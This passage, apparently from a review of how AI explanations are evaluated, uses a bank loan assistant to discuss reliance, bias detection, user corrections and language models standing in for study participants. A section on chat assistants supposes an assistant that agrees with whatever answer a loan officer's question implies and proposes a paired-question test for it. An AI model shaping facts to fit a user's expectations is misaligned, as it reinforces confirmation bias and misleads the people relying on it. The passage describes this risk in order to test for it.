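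How easily people can notice the model's errors also matters. The bike model's mistakes followed a pattern that conflicted with common sense, and people had 16 rounds of feedback to notice it. In the study by He and colleagues, participants had a tutorial before judging ten loans, and the AI was highly confident in two of its three errors. Liu and colleagues tested people on some cases that resembled the model's training data and some that didn't. When predicting reoffending, people were less likely to agree with the AI's wrong predictions on the unfamiliar cases, and occasionally did slightly better than the AI. A bank that tests its AI assistant only on typical applications may therefore underestimate how much its loan officers can improve decisions.

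Interaction didn't add to this benefit. Liu and colleagues let some participants edit the inputs and watch the prediction change. These participants were more likely to find the AI's help useful in the reoffending tasks, but they performed no better, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

The tasks also differ in whether people can check an explanation. Someone who reads an argument about a logic question can compare it with the question and find the flaw. A loan officer who reads that income contributed −0.15 learns what the model did, but not whether the applicant would have repaid. In their earlier version, Cohen and colleagues suggested a different reason, that written explanations suit verbal tasks but overload people working on visual ones. The loan experiment is some evidence against this, because participants could read each application as text and the chat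 still didn't help them. But no experiment here separately varied whether people could check the explanation and whether the task was verbal or visual.

Even natural-language explanations may not help people reject bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that such explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet people overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a non-significant difference. An explanation's tone may also matter. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones. Some of those 24 probably beat the AI by chance, as a few people will in any short test, but chance wouldn't explain why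 persuasive wording lowered the share.

Two less obvious differences could also have helped the bike participants. They could earn a bonus of up to £8.00, compared with £0.50 for the people judging loans, so they had much more reason to question the model. They were also estimating a number, so someone who half-trusted the model could move their estimate halfway towards the model's and still reduce the error, whereas a loan officer has to either approve or refuse.

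### What a change in reliance is worth

Whether a bank should accept less self-reliance in return for more reliance on the AI depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. In He and colleagues' experiment, RAIR was 0.25 higher with the plain menu chat than without explanations, and RSR was 0.34 lower. The table applies these differences to 1,000 loans, assuming that loan officers would respond in the same way. The first case keeps the proportions of the ten-loan example, and the second has a model that is right on 950 loans and officers who are right on 850.

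| | Model 70% right, officers 60% | Model 95% right, officers 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Loans where only the model is right | 300 | 130 |
| Loans where only the officer is right | 200 | 30 |
| Extra correct decisions from higher RAIR | +75 | +32.5 |
| Correct decisions lost from lower RSR | −68 | −10.2 |
| Net change | +7 | +22.3 |
| Model errors that officers catch, without and with the chat | 114 and 46 | 17 and 7 |

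With the weaker model, the chat barely changes the total number of correct decisions. With the stronger model, it adds about 22 correct decisions, but officers catch only 7 of the model's errors instead of 17. The chat with the stronger model is a success if the bank employs officers to increase the number of correct decisions. But it removes more than half of the protection officers provided if their job is to notice when the model wrongly refuses someone like Anna.

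## Can explanations help people find and reduce bias?

A loan model that makes few mistakes overall may still make most of them about one group of people. Explanations might help people notice this and correct the model. They might also help the model's users avoid their own errors of judgement. These two possible benefits need separate tests, because an auditor can find a fault in a model without making any lending decisions, and a loan officer can make biased decisions even when the model is fair.

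Researchers have mostly asked people how fair the model seems, which doesn't test either claim. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments, found that only a few fairness studies recorded whether people followed unfair recommendations. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found no positive effect of explanations on perceived fairness. This doesn't necessarily mean the explanations failed, since a good explanation of an unfair model should lower its fairness rating.

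### Measuring unequal treatment

The simplest group measure, demographic parity, compares approval rates. Suppose the bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The difference is 20 percentage points, and the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, as Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*.

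Equal approval rates are not the same as equal accuracy. If 60 of the men and 50 of the women would repay, a model that identified all of them correctly would still have a 10-point gap in approval rates. Another model could approve 50 people from each group, using accurate predictions for the men and selecting the women at random. This would satisfy demographic parity, but the model would refuse far more creditworthy women than creditworthy men. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare error rates, such as the share of creditworthy applicants in each group that the model refuses.

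Both measures are unreliable with few cases. If an officer approves two of five women and three of five men, the ratio is 0.67, but approving one more woman raises it to 1. An evaluator therefore needs many decisions, usually from many participants, before a change in the ratio is meaningful.

### Planting a bias to see who finds it

To judge whether people can identify a biased model, an evaluator has to know which models are biased, so in a planted-bias test the evaluator creates the bias. For example, the evaluator could train three loan models. The first is trained on data with a planted pattern, in which women repay less often, and has gender as an input. The second is trained on the same data, but its input is a stand-in for gender, such as the university an applicant attended. The third is trained on data without the planted pattern, and the evaluator checks that its approval and error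 rates are similar for men and women. Each participant examines one model with the assistant's help and says whether it treats the groups unfairly.

The clean model is essential because someone who called every model biased would detect every planted fault. Suppose 80% of participants detect the bias with one kind of explanation, but 60% also report bias in the clean model. With another kind, 50% detect the bias and 10% report it in the clean model. The first kind has the higher detection rate, but the second is better at helping participants tell biased models from clean ones.

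Goyal and colleagues planted bias in an experiment with 350 people, but did not include an unbiased model for comparison. They took real loans from the lending website Prosper and invented a gender for each borrower, so that women were more often late with repayments. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw a university instead, which could be a women's college. Everyone judged ten applicants with the model's predictions, and some also saw a bar chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction. In every set of ten, the model predicted timely repayment for two of five women and three of five men.

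The table gives the effect of adding the chart.

| Measure | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the AI was fair (1 to 5) | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Approval rate for women | −13 points | −7 points |
| Approval rate for men | −4 points (not significant) | No change |
| Ratio of women's to men's approval rates | −0.13 | −0.10 |

The explanations exposed the bias when the chart included the word "gender", but not when the model used universities to reach a similar result. In both cases, people then approved fewer women. Those who saw gender on the chart knew that the model was unfair but still shifted their own decisions toward the model's.

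Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Some who saw the chart said that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college, turning the model's bias into an opinion about the college. Another participant, who had already learned that the model was biased, agreed with the prediction that a woman would pay late because she seemed to have "more negatives than positives". Without the bar for gender, the positives would have outweighed the negatives.

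Part of the drop in approvals may come from the scoring. Participants could answer "neutral", which the researchers counted as agreeing with the model. Someone who suspected bias but didn't know what to do about it would count as following the model's refusal. Even so, participants' decisions were fairer than the model's in every condition.

An evaluator who measured only accuracy would have recommended the explanations, because accuracy rose by about four points when the model used gender and two when it used university. The researchers had built the data so that women repaid less often, which meant that following the bias made people more accurate. Historical lending records could have the same effect if past discrimination influenced who repaid.

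After the first ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model had failed the 0.8 test. They also showed some participants in the university groups which colleges were associated with women. Participants then judged ten more applicants. Among those who had charts and a model that used university, the warning alone raised the ratio of approval rates by 0.10, and the warning with the list of colleges raised it by 0.16. The same information had no significant effect on the ratio for participants without charts.

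People who had both the explanation charts and the warnings made decisions about as fair as those of people who had neither. The warnings mostly undid the harm that the charts had caused. If a bank knows that its model is biased and wants fairer decisions, this experiment gives it little reason to add the charts, though combining them with warnings is useful for helping its auditors recognise the bias.

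The effects of explanations may also persist after people stop using the AI. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bidding for rental housing, in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions even after they had lost access to the model. A bank could test for this by having officers judge a final set of applications without the model.

### How a clean explanation can hide discrimination

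The university charts were faithful, since the model did use the university. They did not expose the bias because an explanation of one decision lists the model's inputs, while discrimination is a pattern across many decisions.

Suppose the bank adds postcodes to its model. The bank has 100 applicants from each of two ethnic groups, with the same finances. Eighty people in group A live in the north of the city and 20 in the south, while group B is the other way round. The model approves 40% of applicants from the north and 70% from the south. It therefore approves 46 people from group A and 64 from group B, a ratio of 0.72. Ethnicity isn't an input, so no list of important features will include it. An applicant from the north will learn that her postcode counted against her, and may think this has to do with house prices.

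*FairLay-ML* (2024) presents a tool that changes an applicant's protected attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, and compares the two outputs. This is a good test for direct discrimination, but it won't reveal bias that comes from an input correlated with ethnicity, such as postcode. If the model ignores ethnicity, changing it while keeping the postcode the same will leave the output unchanged. The tool also charts how other inputs correlate with the protected attribute, and these charts are more likely to lead an auditor to the postcodes.

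The style of explanation should therefore match the kind of unfairness. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) tested four styles on more than 160 online workers and found that some may be better at exposing model-wide problems and others at exposing differences between individual cases. An assistant for auditors should be able to answer questions about groups, such as "What share of applicants from each ethnic group does the model approve?" If it can only explain individual decisions, such as Anna's refusal, an auditor could review many cases and still miss a difference between groups.

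### Fairness ratings of two equally biased models

People may also see unfairness in one explanation but miss it in another, even when the models behave identically. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same 14 biographies and AI recommendations. The AI was right about eight, and its six errors all followed gender stereotypes. It mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

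A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. Another third also saw highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research". The rest saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband". The highlights were faithful because the researchers had trained two models with different vocabularies and picked biographies on which the models agreed.

People rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when the explanations highlighted job-related words and 2.54 when they highlighted gendered words, although the recommendations were equally biased. People who thought the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overrode 31%. But the extra overrides were no better targeted at the AI's mistakes. Accuracy was 59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered ones, and the differences weren't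 significant. Gallaga's summary for the University of Texas, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points in overrides between the two kinds of highlight.

The highlights did affect fairness, by changing how errors were split between women and men. Without highlights, people mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Job-related highlights widened the gap. Gendered highlights halved it to 9.7 points, because people mistook fewer of the women professors for teachers but more of the men.

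People can narrow the gap in this way without any skill. Someone who always followed the AI would get 8 of the 14 biographies right, but would mistake three of the four female professors and none of the three male professors for teachers, a gap of 75 percentage points. Someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would average 7 correct answers and, on average, have no gap. An evaluator who sees a gap shrink should therefore check whether people have become better at identifying wrong recommendations or are just overriding the AI more often.

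A company could easily exploit this result by removing gendered words from a model's vocabulary. This could raise the model's fairness rating by a full point without changing any recommendations, and users would then override the model less. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that using a protected attribute doesn't always make a model less fair, and can sometimes help a disadvantaged group. Highlighted words show whether a model uses gender but not how that affects women and men, which an auditor needs to know.

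### Feeding corrections back into the model

Even a user who correctly identifies a bias can't do much about it if the system only explains. Explanatory debugging, which Kulesza and colleagues set out in 2015, lets users correct the model by changing its explanations of its predictions. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022) list its principles in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*. Explanations should be true of the model and complete, but not overwhelming, and users should be able to learn from them gradually. Users should also be able to act on them, undo their changes, and see step by step that the system has responded.

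Users can correct a model by changing how much weight an input gets, or by changing the label on a past case before the model is retrained. They can also correct its reasons. *FairCaipi* adapts Caipi, a method in which the user checks both the prediction and the reasons for it. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a woman will repay late, but the explanation shows that her gender contributed. The user marks the prediction as right for the wrong reason. Caipi then adds copies of her application to the training data with the gender varied and the outcome unchanged, so gender is less useful for predicting late repayment when the model is retrained.

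After retraining, the evaluator has to check more than the cases that the user corrected. Suppose loan officers correct 200 applications, with these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of women's to men's approval rates, corrected applications | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Same ratio, new applications | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Correct predictions of repayment, new applications | 78% | 77% |

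The officers have fixed the cases they saw, and accuracy has hardly dropped, but the correction hasn't generalised, possibly because the model has replaced gender with a correlated feature, such as occupation. The evaluator should also check other groups, because a correction that helps women could harm foreign applicants.

Nakao and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could make useful corrections to a loan model. The model was trained on 1,000 real loan decisions and discriminated by nationality. It approved foreigners at 0.718 times the rate for citizens, compared with 0.854 times in the original decisions. The 388 participants spent 20 minutes exploring 300 applications through an interactive display. They could compare similar applicants, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and drag bars to change the weight of each input. The researchers didn't tell them what was wrong with the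 model.

Of these people, 230 changed some weights. When the researchers averaged everyone's changes, the ratio rose to 0.814, just above the legal threshold. But when they built a separate model from each person's changes, the ratio rose in 115 models and fell in the other 115, as we would expect if people had no idea which changes would help foreigners. The ratio averaged 0.91 in the models that improved and 0.63 in those that got worse. The improvements were larger than the declines, so the feedback may still have contained some useful information.

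The two groups also didn't differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they differed in the weights they gave to other inputs, such as credit risk and the type of loan. Many of those who improved the ratio may therefore have done so by accident, while trying to fix something else. Participants' marks for unfair decisions also suggest this. Nearly 58% were for citizens whom the model had approved, and only 14% were for foreigners whom it had refused. Affordability was the most common concern in participants' comments, so many were probably objecting to loans that they thought people couldn't repay.

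The pooled result also gives little evidence that the improvement would generalise. The researchers averaged the suggested weights for each application separately and kept the original weights where nobody had suggested a change, so the ratio improved on the same applications that people had edited. A bank would need to apply the changes to new applicants and check how well the edited model predicts repayment. It should also give users immediate feedback, which this prototype didn't do, so that someone who sees the ratio fall after moving a bar can move it back.

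Better-targeted feedback can work well. *FairCaipi* reports that its method was fairer and predicted better than a leading alternative that adjusts the data before training. Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, found that feedback on explanations helped an image classifier make more similar numbers of errors for men and women. However, the *FairCaipi* benchmark was a simulation. It is good evidence that a model can learn from sensible corrections, but Nakao and colleagues' results suggest that a bank can't count on untrained users to provide them.

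A bank also has to decide whose idea of fairness counts. In Nakao and colleagues' study, people from different cultural backgrounds marked different numbers of decisions as unfair. If the bank averages everyone's corrections, the largest group of users will have the most influence on the model, and that group may not be the one the model harms.

### Errors of judgement in the user

Explanations can also affect biases unrelated to the model's training data. Three are especially relevant to people who use an AI's advice. Each is a tendency, so a single bad decision doesn't prove that a person has it, and the evaluator needs a comparison.

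| Bias | Meaning | How to measure it with loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Looking for, or giving more weight to, evidence for what one already believes | Record a first decision, then offer equal numbers of reasons for and against it, and count which ones the officer opens and cites |
| Anchoring | Staying too close to the first figure one sees | Show officers different starting figures at random for the same applicant, and compare their final estimates |
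| Automation bias | Accepting a machine's advice despite good evidence against it | Compare how often officers make a particular mistake alone and when the model recommends it |

To test for anchoring, an evaluator could first show half the officers a repayment probability of 0.30 and the other half 0.70. Suppose their final estimates average 0.42 and 0.58. The starting figures differed by 0.40 and the estimates by 0.16, so 40% of the initial difference remained. Being influenced by the figures is clearly a mistake if the officers knew they were random. If the figures came from an accurate model, moving towards them would be sensible, and the evaluator would have to show that the officers moved too far.

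Measuring automation bias requires a similar comparison. If officers wrongly refuse 25% of good applicants on their own and 45% when the model recommends refusal, the advice has added 20 percentage points. Without the first figure, the evaluator would attribute to the model mistakes the officers would have made anyway.

Confirmation bias can also look like good judgement. An officer who only seeks support for her first decision will rarely change it, so she will score well on self-reliance when the model is wrong. Evaluators should therefore check whether she also accepts good advice.

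### An experiment on parole decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing people an AI's bias would make their own decisions fairer. The 48 participants, who had no expertise in parole, decided whether to release prisoners based on their criminal record, age, sex, ethnicity and photograph. The researchers adjusted the records so that each ethnic group and sex had the same histories and the same rate of reoffending. Each participant decided alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, in an order that varied between participants. The recommendations were right half the time, and the bias figures were random.

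| Measure | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy between ethnic groups | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap in accuracy between the sexes | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Agreement with the AI | Not applicable | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| System Usability Scale | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

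Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. The gaps did shrink significantly, but the number of decisions doubled from each condition to the next, which alone would make them shrink. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of direction, and with only four prisoners from each group, even an unbiased person will usually do better on one group by luck. For someone who is right 60% of the time about both groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points with 8 decisions, 19 with 16 and 14 with 32. The observed gaps are all the same size as these or smaller.

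The researchers say a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but that result is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the charts reduced prejudice. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would have avoided the problem.

The study measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, right or wrong, so it doesn't show whether they became better at rejecting bad advice. Agreement fell by about two points with the charts, which wasn't significant. Usability fell more clearly, by nearly eight points compared with the AI's recommendation alone.

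A different approach is to explain the user's bias instead of the model's. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) describes a system that asks people to assess cases and fits a simple model to their answers. It then trains a fairer version of that model and picks the examples most likely to move the person's judgments towards it. A loan officer might learn that he approves older applicants more readily than younger ones with the same finances, and see cases he should have judged differently. To test whether the training works, the bank should compare his decisions on new applications before and after training, with the guidance switched off, because otherwise it might only be measuring how well he follows instructions.

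### Making people think first

A simpler remedy for automation bias is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs with 199 people, who had to make their own decision first, wait for the recommendation, or ask to see it. These designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with the usual practice of showing a recommendation and explanation immediately.

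People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On average, the designs also helped people more if they had a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy mental effort. The officers most inclined to accept advice without thinking may therefore gain the least. Evaluators should report results separately for such groups, because a good average could hide the difference.

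Having people decide before they see the AI's advice isn't enough to prevent overreliance. Everyone in He and colleagues' loan experiment decided first, yet explanations still increased overreliance, even when the chat prompted people to check their reasons. This is compatible with Buçinca and colleagues' results, because they varied when people saw the advice, while He and colleagues varied the explanations that came with it. Deciding first may reduce overreliance, and a persuasive explanation may then bring some of it back.

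A bank could reserve the extra effort for the decisions where it is most likely to help, for example by asking officers to decide first only when the model's score is close to its threshold of 0.60. It would also have to check some of the other cases, since a biased model can make a wrong refusal with high confidence.

### Assistants that agree with the user

Chat creates a further risk, because a user's question can reveal the answer they expect. A loan officer who already wants to refuse Anna might ask, "Her debts are the real problem, aren't they?" A colleague who wants to approve her might ask, "Her debts look manageable, don't they?" An assistant that agreed with both would strengthen their confirmation bias, and each would leave thinking that the model supported their view.

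The fairness experiments above used charts, highlighted words and editable weights, so they can't show how often this happens in conversation. That is worth testing because the language model in Barbu and colleagues' chat rarely flagged requests that conflicted with the earlier conversation.

An evaluator can test the assistant without participants by asking it two versions of each question about the same application, written with opposite assumptions. Both replies should give the same facts, though the wording may differ. If SHAP gives Anna's debts a value of −0.12, both officers should learn that the debts lowered her score, and by how much. The evaluator can then count the pairs in which the assistant changed a fact, left out an inconvenient one or accepted a false assumption.

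To find out whether the assistant affects decisions, the evaluator also needs to control the officers' initial beliefs. Half could read a colleague's note recommending that an applicant be approved, and the other half a note recommending refusal. Some officers in each group would then use the chat, and the rest would read a static report with the same facts. Suppose the favourable note raises approvals by 10 points among officers with the report and by 18 points among those with the chat. The chat would then have made officers rely more on their first impression. If the increase with the chat were only 4 points, the chat would have helped them reconsider.

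## Can language models stand in for human participants?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to give some of the work to language models. In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) paid 48 people £6.50 each to rate six explanations, and collected 17,252 sets of ratings from a language model. Collecting that many sets from people, at the same workload and pay, would have taken about 2,900 participants and cost nearly £19,000.

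Dialogue makes the problem worse because there are too many possible conversations to test. If the loan assistant has 11 functions, a five-question conversation can call them in 161,051 different sequences (11⁵), before counting different wordings. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) concludes that testing with end users is "not feasible" for a system that has to suit many kinds of users and models.

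A language model can take three quite different roles:

| Role | What it does with the loan assistant | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Rates a reply to Anna, or checks it against the tool output | Questionnaires and human annotators |
| Simulated user | Plays Anna and holds a conversation with the assistant | Live conversations |
| Simulated learner | Studies an explanation, then predicts the loan model's output or does another task | Tests of understanding and decision experiments |

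Evidence that a language model can fill one role is only weak evidence that it can fill the others. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* combines the first two roles. Language models simulate users, such as an AI engineer or a business strategist, who question an explanation system for a limited number of rounds. A language model judge then rates the dialogue for qualities such as relevance. This could reveal that the system wanders off topic, but no person takes part, so a high rating doesn't show that people would also rate the dialogue highly.

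### Simulated learners in five tasks

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a user study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models in place of people. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but how closely they matched depended on the model, its memory and how much its outputs varied. Kenny and colleagues ran a larger test with 14 multimodal models (which accept images as well as text) and five human studies, one for each purpose that their metric M_p covers.

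The researchers based their teaching test on the blood alcohol study, but they invented a domain with five unnamed inputs because language models have probably seen the formula for blood alcohol. In every prompt, they asked the model to act as a study participant and gave it five examples with their outcomes. The control prompt contained nothing else. For each example, the causal prompt also named an input that contributed to the outcome, while the counterfactual prompt also showed a changed version with the opposite outcome. The model then predicted 300 new cases with each kind of prompt. The researchers ranked the prompts by accuracy and compared this with the human ranking, in which counterfactuals came first and the control last.

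| Purpose | The model's task | Explanations compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System engagement | Rate how likely it would be to see a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 |
| Knowledge extraction | Predict outcomes in the invented domain | 3 | 0.71 |
| Reliance calibration | Judge who earns more than $50,000, with and without AI advice | 3 | 0.67 |
| Model improvement | Edit a diabetes model's training data in five attempts | 3 | 0.57 |
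| Actionable recommendation | Rate its willingness to carry out a plan for getting a loan | 200 plans | 0.51 |

The overall average was 0.65, with model averages ranging from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. A model could do well on one purpose and badly on another. For example, Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human ranking exactly for teaching and reliance but scored −0.5 for model improvement.

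These correlations are imprecise. With three explanations and no ties, the only possible values are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and a random ranking scores at least 0.5 half the time. Stronger evidence is that eight of the 14 models got the teaching order exactly right, since random guessing would produce about two. Kenny and colleagues treat the human order as fixed, but the three human scores in that study were less than five percentage points apart, so another group of people might have produced a different order.

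The figure for actionable recommendations also measures something different from the other figures. The original materials were unavailable, so the researchers couldn't compare human and model ratings of the same plans. Instead, they measured whether models were less willing to carry out plans that required larger changes. People showed this tendency only moderately, so a model that rated plans purely by the size of the change would score a perfect 1 but be less like a person than a model that scored 0.5.

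The models reproduced large differences more reliably than small ones. Across 26 pairs of explanations, the size of the difference found with human participants correlated at 0.54 with the share of models that ordered the pair correctly. A bank could therefore trust a model more as a substitute for participants when comparing an explanation with no explanation than when choosing between two good designs.

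### Why matching the average is not enough

Suppose the bank tests three explanation methods by how often applicants correctly predict the loan model's decisions. It also runs the test on two language models:

| Explanation method | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 70% | 65% | 85% |
| Feature importance | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Anchors | 62% | 67% | 77% |
| Average | 66% | 66% | 81% |

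Model A has exactly the same average as people but reverses the ranking, so the bank would choose the method that helps applicants least. Model B is 15 percentage points too high throughout, yet it leads the bank to the right choice. Kenny and colleagues compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar enough. A substitute is certain to put explanations i and j in the right order if:

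|ε_i − ε_j| < |μ_i − μ_j|

Here μ is the average human score for an explanation, and ε is the substitute's error on it. Model A's errors are −5 for counterfactuals and 0 for feature importance. This 5-point difference is larger than the 4-point gap between the human scores, and it reverses their order. Model B's errors are all +15, so they cancel out when explanations are compared. Even when the condition fails, the order stays the same if the errors widen the gap between the human scores.

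The bank can check this condition only if it already has the human scores it hoped to avoid collecting. It would therefore have to validate the substitute on earlier studies and assume that the result also holds for the new one. Those earlier studies should measure the outcome the bank cares about, not just which explanation applicants like.

The validation also has to use systems that were not used to choose or tune the substitute. Suppose the bank tries 14 language models that all rank three explanations at random. There is a 92% chance that at least one matches the human order exactly (1 − (5/6)¹⁴). The bank might well choose that model, and would discover the mistake only by testing it on a new study. Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with GPT models and larger Qwen models because these did best in the same five studies, so GPT-5 mini's 0.88 is probably somewhat too high.

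Collecting more responses from the same model makes its ranking of explanations more stable, but people may still rank them differently. On average, 100 responses reproduced 93.4% of the pairwise orderings in a model's full results, and 300 reproduced 96.7%.

### Judges that rate explanations

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five methods, including SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, in the role of a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background. Each of the 17,252 records contains ratings from 1 to 7 for perceived simplicity, clarity, task adequacy, trust calibration, actionability, transparency, faithfulness and interpretability.

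The judge gave its highest average rating to clarity (5.70) and its lowest to actionability (2.89). It rated simplicity 1.84 points lower as an end user than as a developer. The difference is plausible, but the main comparison with human raters averaged over all four roles, so it doesn't show whether real managers or end users would give the same ratings as the judge did in those roles.

That comparison used four text explanations, each rated on eight dimensions. Across the 32 pairs of average ratings, the judge and the 48 people had a rank correlation of 0.69. This is weaker support than it seems, because much of the correlation could come from differences between the dimensions. If people and the judge both rate clarity high and actionability low, the correlation will be fairly high even if the judge can't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

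The correlations within each dimension, which are more relevant to a designer, were 1.00 for simplicity and transparency, 0.80 for faithfulness, 0.39 for clarity, 0.20 for trust calibration and −0.89 for actionability. With only four explanations per dimension, none of these figures is reliable, including the perfect correlations. Still, a bank that used this judge to choose the most actionable explanation would have no good evidence that people would agree with its choice.

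The judge's faithfulness ratings have a more basic problem, because the judge could not run the model. For a single decision, it saw the prediction, some of the inputs and the explanation, which isn't enough to tell whether the explanation is true. For SHAP and LIME, its ratings barely correlated with the results of a deletion test (−0.13). They correlated strongly with the stability of the explanations (0.75), but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect SHAP being both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. The prompt named the explanation method, so the judge may have just based its ratings on SHAP's good reputation.

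Adding a chart to the text also raised the average rating on all eight dimensions, including faithfulness, even though charting a SHAP result doesn't make it more accurate.

The ratings also depend on which model is the judge. When the researchers repeated the text-only ratings with two other models, GPT-5.4's simplicity ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with Claude Opus 4.7's but only 0.09 with Mistral Small 4's. Claude and Mistral showed practically no agreement on interpretability (−0.02). The researchers describe the patterns as broadly similar, which is true of some dimensions but not of these two.

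Judges may do better with narrower questions. Nguyen and colleagues asked a small language model for yes-or-no verdicts on SimXAI's conversations and compared them with a human annotator's:

| Criterion | Agreement, sentiment | Agreement, heart rate | Replies the human passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply preserves the tool output | About 90% | About 90% | 93.6% and 91.5% |
| The question depends on earlier dialogue | About 90% | 76.6% | Not applicable |
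| The reply uses earlier dialogue coherently | Above 80% | Above 80% | 90.9% and 94.7% |

The fall to 76.6% shows that a judge that is accurate in one domain may be less accurate in another, even on the same question. The last column shows that agreement of about 90% on the tool output is unimpressive, because a judge that passed every reply without reading it would agree with the human more than 91% of the time.

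The bank needs to know how many bad replies the judge catches and how many good ones it rejects. SimXAI's test set contained only a handful of unfaithful replies, too few to estimate how many the judge would catch. The bank could create more by changing a number or reversing a sign in correct replies, although a judge that catches these errors may still miss subtler ones.

### What a substitute already knows

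A simulated learner can get a good score without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that identifies someone's profession from a biography. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half the test cases, so a learner that always gave the true label would score only 50%.

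On several datasets, the learners scored above 70% after seeing only the task description and category names. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. Some of the same texts were evidently hard for both the language models and the classifiers.

Explanations then made little difference. One method explained the classifier's dentist category with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 71.2% on the set of biographies that included dentists. Explicitly telling the learners to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores. Explanations helped most on a harder task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

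Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" forces the learner to work out what they mean, but Poché and colleagues showed that this remedy creates a new loophole. They created an explanation that revealed only the name behind each label, and it outperformed every real explanation method they tested. In the bank's case, an explanation could score highest by revealing that "Outcome 1" means refusal, since the learner could then rely on its prior knowledge of lending. The researchers recommend including this kind of names-only explanation as a control. Their learners had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may use explanations better, but they may also have more prior knowledge of the task.

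Kenny and colleagues had the same problem with a second reliance task, which also involved guessing professions from biographies. The models did so well without help that the AI's advice could do little to improve their answers, and the researchers left this task out of their main results. They also checked whether GPT-4o could recall the film study's published ratings. Its answers correlated at only 0.21 with the real ratings, which makes memorisation less likely in that case but doesn't rule it out for the other studies or models.

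### Fatigue, persuasion and effort

People may lose concentration by the tenth application in a study as long as He and colleagues' loan experiment, but a language model doesn't get bored. Kenny and colleagues imitated the mental load of a dashboard by giving models an image of the data and a record of their earlier attempts. In a sample of 420 responses, 21% contradicted the figures in the prompt and 16% misused the earlier results. There is no evidence that people make the same mistakes under load.

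The reliance test also ranked explanations by overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models accept wrong advice as often as people do, or for the same reasons. None of the five tasks involved a conversation about an explanation, so they are only indirect evidence about how people would respond to a chat.

Hong and Roth gave people and language models the same kind of prediction test. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15, but raised people's accuracy by only 2. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since the language models seem to have been free to decline to guess. On the questions that people answered, a language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, while coin tosses would match about half the time. Some people switched from a right prediction to a wrong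 one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail in the explanation. If a language model standing in for people ignored such details, the explanation would look safer than it is.

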